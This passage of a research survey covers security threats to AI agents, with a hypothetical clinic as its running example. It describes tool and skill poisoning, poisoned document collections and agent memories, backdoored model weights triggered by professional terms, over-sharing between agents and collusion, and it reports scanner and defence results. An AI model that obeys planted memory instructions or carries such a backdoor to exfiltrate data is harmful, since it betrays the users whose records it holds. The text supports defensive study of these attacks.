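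In June 2026, CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for the European Union's institutions, described a skill called "DeepSeek-Claw", whose name suggested a connection with the AI company DeepSeek. The skill tricked developers and their agents into running malicious installation steps, so the harm could begin before anyone used it for a task.

### Reviewing and scanning tools

The main replies to these threats cover different cases:

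| Reply | Misleading description | Malicious code | Harmful update | Operator keeps data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanning descriptions | Partly | No | If repeated after each change | No |
| Scanning code | No | Partly, if the code is available | If repeated after each change | No |
| Pinning versions | No | No | Yes, for the parts it covers | No |
| Signing by verified publishers | No | No | Stops updates by impostors | No |
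| Isolating tools | Limits what the tool can obtain | Limits what the tool can open | Limits the damage | Limits what reaches the operator |

A registry can review tools before listing them, and users can scan them again before installing them. Shaikh and Montaruli built a scanner from the checks that security guidance recommends for tool descriptions. It rejected 20 of their 45 attack scenarios and 7.2% of 125 benign descriptions.

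Code scanners have a similar trade-off. In *MalTool*, Hu and colleagues tested six scanners on 13 kinds of harmful behaviour, in small standalone tools and hidden inside real ones. The table gives the results for one behaviour, reading local files and sending them to an attacker. False alarms are the share of benign code repositories that a scanner flagged, and they vary by tool type.

| Scanner | Missed, standalone | Missed, hidden in a real tool | False alarms |
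|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | 99.0% | 0% |
| Bandit | 65.0% | 12.7% | 50.6–82.4% |
| Semgrep | 100% | 59.9% | 8.2–26.7% |
| Tencent A.I.G | 24.0% | 49.0% | 22.2–47.1% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 7.0% | 20.0% | 0–1.9% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 13.0% | 35.8% | 25.7–58.8% |
| All six combined | 4.0% | 7.5% | 50.6–82.4% |

Running all six scanners caught most of the thefts but flagged about two-thirds of the benign repositories. Two researchers checked 200 of the flagged tools by hand and found none that was clearly malicious. Cisco's scanner appears to be much better than the others at detecting this behaviour, but it missed at least 90% of the tools that searched for stored passwords. Some scanners did better on hidden code partly because they tend to flag harmless tools. Scanners that need source code cannot examine a tool that runs only on its provider's server.

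False alarms are especially costly because malicious tools are rare. Suppose 0.16% of a registry's tools are malicious, as in Liu and colleagues' sample, and a scanner has the detection rate (44%) and false-alarm rate (7.2%) of Shaikh and Montaruli's. The share of flagged tools that are really malicious would be:

(0.0016 × 0.44) / (0.0016 × 0.44 + 0.9984 × 0.072) ≈ 1%

Reviewers would have to clear about a hundred harmless tools for each malicious one.

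*Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) found that marketplaces reported between 6% and 46.8% of their skills as suspicious. When five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills from one marketplace, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but only 33 were flagged by all five. Users who see so many warnings may start to ignore them.

Holzbauer and colleagues then checked 2,887 flagged skills against the software projects that contained them. For example, a skill that handles passwords looks less suspicious inside an established password manager. Only 15 cases (0.52%) remained suspicious, and the check cost about one US cent per skill. Two important limits are that the check excluded ClawHub, where several of the known campaigns took place, and that an attacker could build a convincing project around a malicious skill.

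Scanning by registries has also let real attacks through. *MalSkills* reports 262 previously unknown malicious skills in three registries that already had security checks.

### Pinned versions, verified publishers and isolation

A tool that passes review can change afterwards. Invariant Labs recommended that agent software pin each tool by recording a hash, a short fingerprint that changes whenever the content does, and checking it before use. Ten days after the first demonstration, Invariant Labs' *Introducing MCP-Scan* (2025) announced a scanner that looks for both poisoned descriptions and changes made after approval. Pinning does not help if the original version was malicious. A hash of the description also does not detect changes to code on the provider's server, which the operator can make without altering the description. Pinning also delays security fixes until someone approves the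 new version.

Signing addresses a different weakness, impersonation. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP systems, notes that registries may accept a server without checking who is registering it, so an attacker can list one that appears to belong to a well-known service. It recommends tying each server's identity to a cryptographic key and warning users about new or unverified servers. A signature would show the clinic that its reminder tool came from the company it had chosen, but not whether that company was honest.

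Some registries link to a skill's code on GitHub instead of storing a copy. If the owner renames their account, someone else may be able to claim the old name and replace the skill. Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills exposed this way through seven abandoned repositories, including one skill with 2,032 downloads. They reserved the account names to prevent attacks, and recommended that registries distribute immutable copies and authenticate publishers more strongly.

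Two research systems try to automate trust in a tool. *CLAWGUARD* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge each skill before its first use and again whenever its content changes. Across five models, the system raised the average share of attacks blocked from 56.67% to 86.67% on a test of malicious skills, and from 62.10% to 89.50% on MCPTox. CLAWGUARD also checks every tool call against rules, so these results do not isolate the benefit of judging skills. TRUSTDESC writes a new description from the tool's code. This could remove a misleading description, but as *Weighing the Envelope* (2026) points out, it relies on the code being trustworthy.

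Isolation limits the harm from a tool that gets past these checks. To contain malicious code, the clinic could run the reminder tool in a sandbox that has no access to the assistant's files and can connect only to the reminder service. The sandbox would not stop ContextLeak, in which the agent itself hands over the data. To limit that threat, the clinic would need to use the reminder tool in a separate session that contains only the names and appointment times the tool requires.

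Limits designed for other purposes can help protect against tool poisoning. Shaikh and Montaruli found attack success rates of 16.6% in the framework Pydantic AI, which rejects tools with duplicate names, and 4.6% in AG2, which restricts how tools execute. None of the 12 frameworks had a deliberate defence against these attacks.

Official guidance has changed faster than the software. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that catalogues software risks, now lists tool poisoning among the main risks for MCP, and the US National Security Agency has published warnings about deploying the protocol. But when Shaikh and Montaruli sent five disclosures of their findings to four vendors, the vendors rejected all five. An organisation like the clinic cannot assume that its framework checks tools, so it has to arrange the scanning, pinning and isolation itself.

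The clinic can also seek a contract that restricts how operators use the data they keep. Li and Xu's privacy score gives an outside provider an exposure weight of 0.8 with such a contract and 1.0 without one. The researchers chose these weights by judgement, not measurement, but the weights reflect that an operator under contract still holds the data.

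## Poisoned documents, memories and model weights

Poisoning means corrupting something that a system stores and uses later. For an agent, this could be a collection of documents it searches, the memory it keeps between sessions, or the weights of its model. An ordinary prompt injection can take effect only during the task in which the agent reads it, whereas poisoned material can go unnoticed for months and then harm people who never had any contact with the attacker.

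| | One-off injection | Poisoned document | Poisoned memory | Backdoored weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How long it lasts | Until the task ends | Until someone removes the document | Until someone removes the entry and anything derived from it | As long as anyone uses the model |
| What sets it off | The agent reads the text | A search on a matching subject | A session that loads the entry | An input that contains the trigger |
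| Who is affected | The user whose agent reads it | Everyone whose agent searches the collection | Everyone who shares the memory, often one person | Everyone who runs the model |
| How to remove it | End the session | Delete the document and its copies in the search index | Find and delete every affected entry | Replace the model |

Much of the research on poisoning measures whether an agent's behaviour changed, for example whether it gave bad advice or made a payment. Such a change is evidence that an attacker can influence the agent, but not that private data left the system.

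### Poisoned document collections

Agents often search large collections through retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). Software first splits the documents into short passages and converts each one into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the software converts it in the same way and adds the passages with the most similar vectors to the model's context. A common measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector q and the passage's vector d:

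similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

This score depends on what a passage is about, not on who wrote it or whether it is true, so a planted passage on the right subject can rank as high as a genuine one.

Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, tested how highly an attacker's passage ranks against other documents in search results. They ran 1,000 queries on each of three subjects, with 10,000 documents per subject. A keyword search picked 100 candidates, and a model called a reranker scored them alongside the attacker's passage. A passage containing only relevant information reached the top five in at least 99.6% of queries with all eight rerankers. Adding an overt instruction lowered the rate to between 62.4% and 69.6%. Rerankers therefore give some protection against crude injections, although they are designed to score relevance. The attacker in this study replies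 to searches as they arrive, which is easier than planting a document and waiting for a suitable question.

Two earlier attacks, PoisonedRAG and AgentPoison, drew researchers' attention to stored data. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that the PoisonedRAG study measured how a model behaves when its database already contains poison, so it assumed the attacker had access. AgentPoison, from 2024, attacked the memories and document collections of agents. Piet, Das and colleagues (2026) report in *Trojan Hippo* that it succeeded more than 80% of the time with less than 0.1% of the store poisoned, but its attacker could write to the store directly. Both attacks changed what models did, but neither study measured the theft of private data.

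EchoLeak is more direct evidence of a privacy risk. In that attack, Copilot retrieved an attacker's email and leaked internal data. The email came from a mailbox, which anyone can add to by sending a message.

An organisation can record the origin of every document and keep material from outsiders in a separate collection. The clinic's assistant could then look up staff procedures in an index that only staff can edit, and search incoming attachments only when a task requires them. Neither PoisonedRAG nor AgentPoison reports results for this arrangement, but researchers have measured the effect of recording origins in agents' memories.

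### How poison passes from one session to another

Microsoft (2026) defines memory poisoning as injecting unauthorised instructions or "facts" into an assistant's memory, which the assistant treats as the user's own preferences. In 60 days of reviewing links in email traffic, Microsoft found 50 distinct attempts by companies to influence assistants' memories for advertising. The companies were trying to change the assistants' recommendations, not to obtain private data.

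An agent's software typically adds to memory at the end of a session and retrieves from it at the start of the next. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, write this cycle as two equations:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

Mₜ is the memory after session t, τₜ is the record of that session, and U is whatever the system does to store that record. At the start of session t, the function ρ uses the user's request xₜ to select the memories cₜ that enter the context. An email that the agent reads in session 3 is part of τ₃, so it can affect M₃ and every later session, even if the agent never opens the email again.

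For example, an email might falsely present forwarding invoices to an outside address as the user's preference. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the preference might leak every later invoice too. Memory can also give the text more authority. Piet and colleagues explain that software usually places retrieved memories in the system prompt, which models learn to trust, whereas the original email arrived as a tool result.

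Yang and colleagues tested this process on 155 sequences of sessions, built from AgentDojo's office, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Their attacker's only action was to add text to one tool result. The table shows results for GPT-5.6-Luna on the 93 sequences that stayed within one type of work. The last column covers a version of the attack tuned automatically to each memory system.

| Memory system | What it stores | Poison stored | Poison retrieved | Attacker's goal carried out | Goal carried out, tuned attack |
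|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes | 98.9% | 89.8% | 21.0% | 44.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of entities and relations | 98.4% | 33.4% | 7.8% | 9.3% |
| Letta | Memory in several layers | 98.9% | 64.9% | 15.3% | 46.3% |
| Mem0 | Extracted facts | 60.8% | 56.7% | 7.9% | 21.0% |
| Memora | Linked facts and episodes | 97.9% | 86.2% | 20.4% | 29.8% |

The "Stored" column is a share of sequences, and the other columns are shares of later tasks. Four of the systems stored the poison almost every time, so they differed mostly at retrieval. In one Graphiti run, the system stored the planted text word for word, but its search returned short facts that left the text out. Mem0 probably lost some of the poison earlier, when it reduced each session to a few facts.

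A full memory offers some protection. When Yang and colleagues loaded about 50 ordinary conversations into memory and then mixed the four types of work, the tuned attack reached at most 5.3% of later tasks on any system, and none on Letta. On Memora, however, the agent still carried out the attacker's goal at least once in 45.2% of these task sequences.

Poison also spreads within an agent's memory. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may store a record of the action, which can later look like established practice. In the single-domain tests, entries created or altered after the original attack appeared in 18% to 40% of the tasks that retrieved poison, depending on the system. Tuning raised this range to 37% to 63%. Deleting only the original entry would therefore often leave some poison behind. These tests measured the agents' actions in a sandbox, not whether private data reached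 an attacker.

### The July 2026 attack on personal agents

Constantin listed poisoned memory as one of four ways researchers broke AI agents over about ten days in July 2026. That month, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues published MemGhost, an attack that plants a false memory in an agent with a single email. The attacker does not know which model the victim uses and gets no feedback, but can practise on a similar agent beforehand.

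An attack counted as successful only if the agent saved the false memory, did not reveal this in its reply, and behaved differently in a later session because of the memory. Across 56 test cases, MemGhost succeeded in 87.5% against OpenClaw running GPT-5.4 when the agent checked the mail in the background, and in 75.0% when the user had asked it to. The rates for Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in Claude Code's development kit, were 71.4% and 48.2%. Five simpler, handwritten attacks never succeeded against either model.

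The false memories concerned matters such as health, money and computer security. The study measured changes in behaviour, not data theft. The researchers inserted 200 false memories directly into an OpenClaw agent and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. The success rates partly reflect this selection, so they do not apply to false memories in general.

Existing defences did poorly. The detector DataSentinel missed 91.6% of the emails, and Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist prompt injection, still saved the false memory in 49.1% of cases. AgentDoG, which audits the agent's whole sequence of actions, missed 93.5% of attacks on OpenClaw and 40.4% on Claude Code's kit.

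Zhang and colleagues also tried having the user ask the agent to report what it had checked and done. The attack's rate of complete success fell to 1.8% on OpenClaw and 23.2% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, mainly because the replies revealed the attack. OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the request helps only if the user reads the report, recognises the problem and deletes the entry.

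Other work shows similar effects on real products. *Hidden in Memory* (2026) induced ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to store invented facts about a user, and found that prompt-based defences worked inconsistently. In *Your Agent, Their Asset*, a live OpenClaw agent read in its memory that its owner habitually gave refunds, then issued six unauthorised ones worth $867.97, causing a loss of money but not of data.

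### Stealing private data through memory

Piet and colleagues measured data exfiltration in an attack called Trojan Hippo, in which a single email plants an instruction that stays inactive until the user discusses finance, health, legal matters, tax or identity documents. The agent then emails the attacker what the user has said. Unlike a one-off injection, which can take only what the agent can reach at the time, this attack can capture information the user discloses later.

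The researchers built a simulated email assistant and gave it invented personal data. Their attacker knows the assistant's instructions, tools and type of memory, but can influence it only by sending email. The researchers used an automated process to tune the attack for each topic and type of memory, then tested it on four new cases per topic.

They also tested four defences. The first stores only what the user writes, not the assistant's replies or tool results. The second tracks whether a session has read outside content and, if it has, saves nothing from that session. The third limits each stored entry to 80 characters. The fourth is a form of information-flow control, which labels data by origin and permitted readers and blocks actions that would violate the labels' restrictions. The version tested blocks all outgoing email in any session that has read the inbox or retrieved a memory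 derived from it.

The table shows results for Gemini 3.1 Pro after 100 harmless sessions. The first figure in each cell is the attack success rate, the share of test cases in which the data reached the attacker. The second figure is the average success rate on seven kinds of ordinary work when there is no attack.

| Defence | List the agent edits | Extracted facts (Mem0) | Searchable conversations (RAG) | Full history in context |
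|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85% / 74% | 80% / 94% | 85% / 99% | 100% / 86% |
| Store only the user's words | Not applicable | 10% / 76% | 5% / 89% | 5% / 75% |
| Save nothing after reading outside content | 0% / 54% | 5% / 66% | 5% / 71% | 0% / 57% |
| Limit entries to 80 characters | 85% / 59% | 20% / 79% | 30% / 89% | Not applicable |
| Information-flow control | 0% / 51% | 0% / 65% | 0% / 71% | 0% / 57% |

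There were four cases for each of five topics, so a rate of 5% is one case in 20. An assistant with no memory also had a rate of 5%, so some of the remaining successes may not have depended on memory. The results also varied with the order of the harmless sessions. When Piet and colleagues reordered them 20 times for the full-history memory, the attack succeeded in every test in 14 orderings and much less often in the other six.

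Newer or larger models may be harder to attack. Attacks tuned against GPT-5-mini succeeded 70% of the time on GPT-5 with searchable conversations, but never with Mem0. Piet and colleagues did not tune the attack to GPT-5, so a determined attacker could probably succeed more often.

The two defences that track origins almost eliminated the theft, but they severely limited some kinds of work. An assistant that saves nothing after reading outside content cannot remember a new address that a patient emails. Under the information-flow rule, the clinic's assistant could not read a patient's email and then reply without a staff member's help. An assistant that stores only the user's words remains more useful, but it would forget plans it had drafted itself. With searchable conversations, its success rate on tasks that required recalling its earlier answers fell from 95% to 25%.

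### Reviewing and separating memories

A less drastic approach is to review each entry before saving it. A-MemGuard, which compares entries to find those that do not fit, reduced attack success by over 95% in results cited by Piet and colleagues. Reviews may work less well against subtler poison. The benchmark *MemPoison* (2026) found that defences applied when an agent writes to memory weaken sharply once attacks go beyond direct corruption. An entry may be harmful only in combination with another or in a particular situation, so reviewing it alone would reveal nothing wrong.

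Defences against ordinary injection scan for suspicious text as it arrives, so they do not fill this gap. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) found that they give incomplete protection against memory poisoning. By the time the agent uses a poisoned memory, the email that produced it may be long gone. A record of each entry's origin would at least let an administrator find every entry that came from that email.

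Separate memories for each user or task would limit the number of victims. If the clinic's assistant kept one memory per patient, a false note from one patient's email could not affect how it handled another patient's record. But poison could still affect work that used the same memory, and the assistant could no longer apply what it learned from one patient to another. Yang and colleagues did not test this arrangement. In their mixed sequences, where all tasks shared one memory, poison aimed at one type of work took effect less often during other types, so separation would block a real but less common route for the attack.

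Poisoned content can also spread through memory files that several agents share. Researchers at Anthropic and the Swiss university EPFL found that a one-paragraph warning cut this spread to nearly zero, according to The Hacker News' *AI "Mind Viruses" Can Spread Between Agents Through Persistent Prompt Files* (2026).

### Backdoored model weights

A poisoned document or memory can mislead an agent even if its underlying model is sound. The planted text is in the agent's context, where a filter might find it, and the model behaves normally once the text is removed. If the model itself has a backdoor, an honest user's question can trigger it without any planted text, so screening incoming text would not prevent the attack. Zhang and Pei note that backdoors can survive later safety training.

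Zhang and Pei's attack, Back-Reveal, uses this idea to steal data. The attacker takes an openly available model, trains it further on examples of the harmful behaviour, and publishes it as a specialist assistant for some profession. A user downloads it and runs it in an agent that can read stored information about the user and make web requests. When a question contains the trigger, a combination of ordinary terms from the profession, the model looks up the user's information and sends it to the attacker in what looks like a routine search. It also answers the question, so the user has no obvious reason to be suspicious.

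The researchers tested three models in three fields: livestreaming, Alzheimer's care, and education in AI. They counted an activation when the model read the stored information and then sent a request to the attacker's server. They tested each combination of model, field and trigger length with 1,000 questions containing the trigger. To measure false activations, they used 5,000 general questions. The table covers triggers of two or three terms.

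| Model | Activation rate | False activation rate | General ability, original / backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 95.8–97.0% | 0.2–0.3% | 7.89 / 7.82 |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 96.4–97.6% | 0.2–0.3% | 8.05 / 7.98 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 97.2–98.1% | 0.1–0.2% | 8.21 / 8.14 |

Activation rates ranged from 94.3% to 98.8% for triggers of one to five terms. Scores on MT-Bench, a conversation test used here to measure general ability, fell by about 0.9%. A buyer who compared models only on ordinary benchmarks would be unlikely to notice the difference. The models issued requests to pass on stored data, but only in a sandbox with invented users, so no real person's data leaked.

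#### Leakage over several turns

The attacker's server can also return text that leads the agent to ask follow-up questions, and the user may answer with further private details. Zhang and Pei estimated how much an attacker could collect this way, but did not measure it in real conversations. They assumed a profile of ten facts, such as a name and location, and up to two new facts per successful turn. The chance p that a turn succeeds is:

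p = c × (activation rate) × (delivery rate)

The delivery rate is the share of the attacker's replies that get through the system's filters, and c is the chance that the user continues the conversation and the trigger remains present. With a fully cooperative user (c = 1), they estimated that about 7.8 of the ten facts would leak in five turns. The estimate falls to 5.2 facts at c = 0.75, 2.6 at c = 0.5, and 0.8 at c = 0.25.

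The first of these figures is an upper bound and may be too high even for a cooperative user. The paper's formula for the expected number of leaked facts after T turns is:

E[leaked] ≈ min(2(p + p² + … + pᵀ), 10)

With the paper's own activation and delivery rates, the formula gives about 5 to 6.5 leaked facts after five turns, depending on the filter. It assumes that the attack ends at the first failed turn. If later turns can still succeed after a failure, the figure is about 7.8, which may be what the researchers calculated. Either way, the amount leaked depends heavily on whether people answer the agent's questions, and the study had no human participants.

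#### Checking a downloaded model

Zhang and Pei tested two filters, NeMo Guardrails and LLM Guard, and neither stopped Back-Reveal. The filters inspect the text that a search returns, but Back-Reveal steals data through the outgoing request. Zhang and Pei recommend, but did not test, restricting requests to approved sites, inspecting the contents of each request, and preventing any one task from both reading private memory and contacting arbitrary addresses. Restricting destinations could block data theft through a misled model as well as a backdoored one.

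They also recommend verifying who produced a model and testing it for backdoors before use, but again report no results. Their false activation rates of 0.1% to 0.3% suggest that such tests could work if the tester examined the model's tool calls as well as its answers. At those rates, 5,000 general questions would set off the backdoor about 5 to 15 times. The clinic could improve its chances of finding a backdoor by testing the model on invented patients, with questions in the vocabulary its staff use. The test could still miss a trigger that rarely occurs in that vocabulary.

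## Leaks among several agents, and collusion

A clinic that divides its work among several agents creates new ways for patient data to leak. The agents may share more data with one another than the work requires, an outsider may question several honest agents and combine their answers, or several hostile agents may coordinate to get data out of an honest one. Only the last case is collusion in the strict sense. *TAMAS* (2025), a benchmark of attacks on multi-agent systems, similarly describes colluding agents as adversarial agents that deliberately coordinate toward the attacker's goal while the rest of the system remains honest.

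| Problem | Who is hostile | Example at the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Excess sharing inside a team | Nobody, necessarily | The scheduling agent sends a whole medical record to an agent that checks insurance |
| Combined answers | One questioner | Someone gets the date of a visit from one agent and the specialist's name from another |
| Collusion | Two or more coordinated agents | Agents posing as an auditor and a hospital vouch for each other's request for records |

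These problems need different remedies. Filtering the messages between the clinic's own agents would reduce excess sharing, but it would not stop an outsider from combining answers that are harmless on their own.

### Excess sharing inside a team

El Yagoubi and colleagues describe a healthcare workflow in which a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation but sent the patient's complete medical record to a verification agent. A reviewer who checked only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

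The AgentLeak benchmark measures how often agents leak private data. Its 1,000 scenarios, run on five models from 2024, produced 4,979 usable runs. In each run, a single agent did the task, and then a coordinator did the same task by delegating work to a second agent. The typical scenario had 29 private fields, of which the task required three. A channel counted as leaking if at least one field that the task did not require appeared in it.

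| Where the researchers looked | One agent | Two agents |
|---|---|---|
| Final output | 43.2% | 27.2% |
| Messages between agents | Not applicable | 68.8% |
| Shared memory | Not applicable | 46.7% |
| Any of these | 43.2% | 68.9% |

Final outputs leaked less often with two agents. El Yagoubi and colleagues suggest that dividing the work may have helped, but note that the coordinator also received more structured instructions, which could have made its answers less wordy. The experiment does not separate these explanations.

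In 41.7% of runs, the final output was clean but a message or memory entry contained a leak. The paper calls this the share of violations that an output-only audit would miss, but it is a share of all runs. Leaks occurred in 68.9% of runs, so such an audit would have missed about 61% of the runs with a leak (41.7 / 68.9).

| Model | Final output leaked | Messages leaked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% |
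| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% |

All five models leaked more in messages to other agents than in final outputs to the user. GPT-4o leaked far less than GPT-4o-mini in final outputs, but slightly more in messages. How much a model leaks to users is therefore a poor predictor of how much it leaks to other agents.

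Attacks made little difference to how often these leaks occurred. Messages leaked in 69.3% of runs with no attacker, and in 70.6% and 66.3% at the benchmark's two levels of attack. Agents seem to have over-shared because they passed on the full background of a task when they delegated it.

#### Whether internal sharing counts as a leak

One objection to these figures is that if the clinic runs both agents on the same system, a message between them reaches no outsider. A doctor who hands a colleague a whole file when one page would do is careless, but the file stays in the hospital. On this view, the 68.8% rate reflects unnecessary detail in the agents' messages more than harm to patients.

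El Yagoubi and colleagues anticipate this objection by distinguishing a breach of policy, an increase in risk, and an actual breach of confidentiality. They say AgentLeak mainly measures breaches of policy, and they do not claim that every case of internal over-sharing exposes data to an outsider. They count it anyway for two reasons. Data protection laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, require organisations to minimise the data they use internally. Extra copies are also dangerous, because a compromised agent can read them and logs may keep them longer than intended.

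Both reasons are sound, but the rates depend on how strictly the researchers applied the principle. According to the paper, each channel has its own list of permitted fields, but its table of definitions treats all the private data as unauthorised for internal sharing. Under that stricter rule, a scheduling agent would leak by telling its assistant which patient to book. The 68.8% figure is best understood as the share of runs in which agents exceeded a strict minimisation rule, not as an estimate of how often data reached someone who should not have it.

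In *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, a later study of who received the data, Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026) ran 485 AgentLeak scenarios with teams of two to ten agents. They kept the tasks and permissions fixed and changed only the size and structure of the team. The share of scenarios with a leak in any channel stayed between 60.6% and 62.8%.

The structure did affect where the data went. The table shows how often a protected fact reached an agent outside the original pair. The ranges cover runs with and without an attacker.

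| Team | Protected fact reached an added agent |
|---|---|
| Original two agents | 0% (there were no added agents) |
| One coordinator and six workers | 34.4–38.6% |
| Four, seven or ten agents that all communicate directly | 43.1–47.8% |
| Seven agents in a two-level hierarchy | 49.9–52.2% |

Without an attacker, the leakage rate was 45.6% for four agents that communicated directly and 44.7% for ten, so larger teams were not always worse. The hierarchy, in which requests passed through intermediate agents, spread private facts most widely. With the same team structure, leakage differed roughly 150-fold depending on the software framework.

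This result depends partly on the permissions. The added agents were not permitted to receive the protected fact, so any transfer to them counted against the system. In a real clinic, an added insurance agent might need a patient's insurance number to do its job. The study therefore shows how far data can travel when nobody updates the permissions, but is less informative about a well-planned team.

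#### Filtering messages by recipient

Filtering final outputs does not reduce leakage in internal messages. In one of El Yagoubi and colleagues' tests, an output filter cut leakage in final outputs from 48% to 1% but left internal leakage at 31%. Instructing the agents to respect privacy reduced internal leakage only to 29%.

The researchers then built a prototype that removed unneeded private fields from messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, internal leakage fell from 31.5% to 2.4%, and task success fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When they instead prevented agents from sharing any sensitive data, in a separate set of 50 scenarios, agents completed only 35% to 65% of tasks.

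Ogundoyin and Ikram tried to reduce this drawback with a filter called RECONS. It searches a message for private data, checks whether the recipient is allowed to have it, and disguises or removes only what the recipient is not allowed to have.

| Filter | Unauthorised disclosures remaining | Permitted disclosures preserved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96.7% | Not reported |
| Remove all detected private data | 28.3% | 20.5% |
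| RECONS | 29.25% | 94.1% |

Checking the recipient preserved far more useful information than removing everything the detector found, and protected private data almost as well. But more than a quarter of the unauthorised disclosures still got through, and in 95.5% of those cases the detector had missed the private data, so further progress depends mainly on better detection. RECONS also needs a record of who may receive what, which the clinic would have to write and keep up to date.

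### Combining harmless answers

A recipient-aware filter assumes that someone can identify the private fact in a message. In compositional leakage, no message contains it.

Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025), in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, illustrate this with three honest agents that each hold one table. One table links customer numbers to names, another links customer numbers to purchases, and the third holds information from insurance claims. An outsider questions each agent in turn:

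| Table | What the outsider learns | What it reveals alone |
|---|---|---|
| Purchases | A certain customer number bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit | A shopping list with no name |
| Names | That number belongs to John | John is a customer |
| Insurance claims | There is no diagnosed heart condition | Nothing about current symptoms |

Together, the answers suggest that John is monitoring himself for a heart problem that no doctor has diagnosed. None of the agents had this information, so none could have marked it as private. The conclusion could be wrong, since John might have bought the equipment for a relative, but an employer who believed it could still treat him unfairly.

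The example makes the attack somewhat easier than it would be in practice, because a real insurer would probably refuse to discuss a named person's claims. Other combinations involve less obviously private material. In another of the paper's examples, an outsider combines flight bookings, payment methods, personal details and approvals to identify an employee who travelled at the company's expense.

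The paper writes the sensitive fact s* as a function of what the attacker has accumulated:

s* = g(Sᴬ)

Sᴬ contains what the attacker knew at the start and all the questions and answers so far. The function g represents how the attacker combines them. A check on one answer examines only a small part of Sᴬ, so every answer can pass even when s* is highly sensitive. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that a chain of agents can leak substantially even if each agent meets its own privacy limit.

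#### How often the attack worked

Patil and colleagues built 119 scenarios that require combining several agents' answers. Some lead to sensitive conclusions and others to harmless ones. A harmless request might link purchase histories for a legitimate purpose. Including harmless requests prevents a defence from scoring well by refusing everything.

The attacker ran on Qwen3-32B and could only ask questions. The researchers gave it a correct plan for which information to collect and in what order. A real attacker would have to work this out, so the results are an approximate upper bound on leakage, though a more capable model might carry out the same plan more successfully.

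They tested six ways for the honest agents to decide whether to answer:

- **Plain reasoning.** The agent thinks step by step about the question, using only its own data.
- **Reasoning with a list.** The agent also receives a list of sensitive combinations.
- **Reasoning with a list and history.** The agent also considers the earlier questions.
- **Reasoning about intent.** The agent also estimates what the asker already knows and could infer from the answer.
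- **Self-voting.** One agent makes the decision several times and refuses if any of its votes is a refusal.
- **Group voting.** The agents pool their histories of questions and answers, and a single vote to refuse is enough to block the request.

In each cell below, the first figure is the share of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed to infer the fact. The second is the share of harmless scenarios in which the asker got the right answer.

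| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reasoning | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| With a list | 35.8% / 76.4% | 33.7% / 67.3% | 75.9% / 64.4% |
| With a list and history | 29.8% / 64.4% | 39.1% / 73.9% | 92.1% / 64.0% |
| Reasoning about intent | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
| Self-voting | 97.1% / 57.4% | 92.7% / 61.0% | 81.1% / 65.6% |
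| Group voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

According to the paper's summary, this kind of reasoning blocks about 39% of sensitive queries, but that figure is for Gemini with the list and history. Reasoning alone blocked 31.1% on Qwen and 34.1% on Gemini.

Even these lower figures probably overstate the protection. With plain reasoning, Qwen's agents failed to deliver the answer in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios and in the same share of harmless ones (100 − 68.9). Gemini's agents failed in 34.1% of both. If the agents had recognised the sensitive requests, they should have blocked them more often than the harmless ones. Many of the "blocked" attacks may therefore have failed for the same reasons that harmless requests did, such as a mistake partway through the plan.

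Reasoning about intent blocked 89% to 97% of sensitive queries, but made agents more cautious with everyone. Compared with plain reasoning, success on harmless requests fell by about 12 percentage points on Qwen and 13 on Gemini, but only 2 on GPT-5. Group voting blocked slightly fewer sensitive queries, at 86% to 90%, and harmless requests succeeded about as often as with plain reasoning. The best of the simpler methods did better than group voting on harmless requests, by about 6 points on Qwen and 4 on Gemini.

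A stricter score counts a pair of scenarios as a success only if the agents blocked the sensitive request and answered the matching harmless one. Gemini with group voting scored highest, at 61.8%.

All the defences except plain reasoning also depend on the list of sensitive combinations. Someone at the clinic would have to anticipate that a purchase history and a claims record could reveal a health concern, and agents might miss a combination that nobody had listed. In group voting, the agents also share their questions and answers with one another. This is reasonable inside one organisation, but if a pharmacy's agent and an insurer's agent pooled their histories, they would exchange the kind of information that AgentLeak counts as excess sharing.

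#### A search that found no reconstructed secrets

Patil and colleagues designed scenarios in which the answers could be combined, while Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for the same effect in tasks not designed to produce it. They examined 172,949 pairs of agents and asked whether combining the two agents' information revealed a protected fact that neither had alone. An automated judge flagged 503 pairs, but the researchers checked them by hand and rejected them all. In 443 pairs, they found no evidence of the true fact, and in the other 60, one of the agents already had it word for word.

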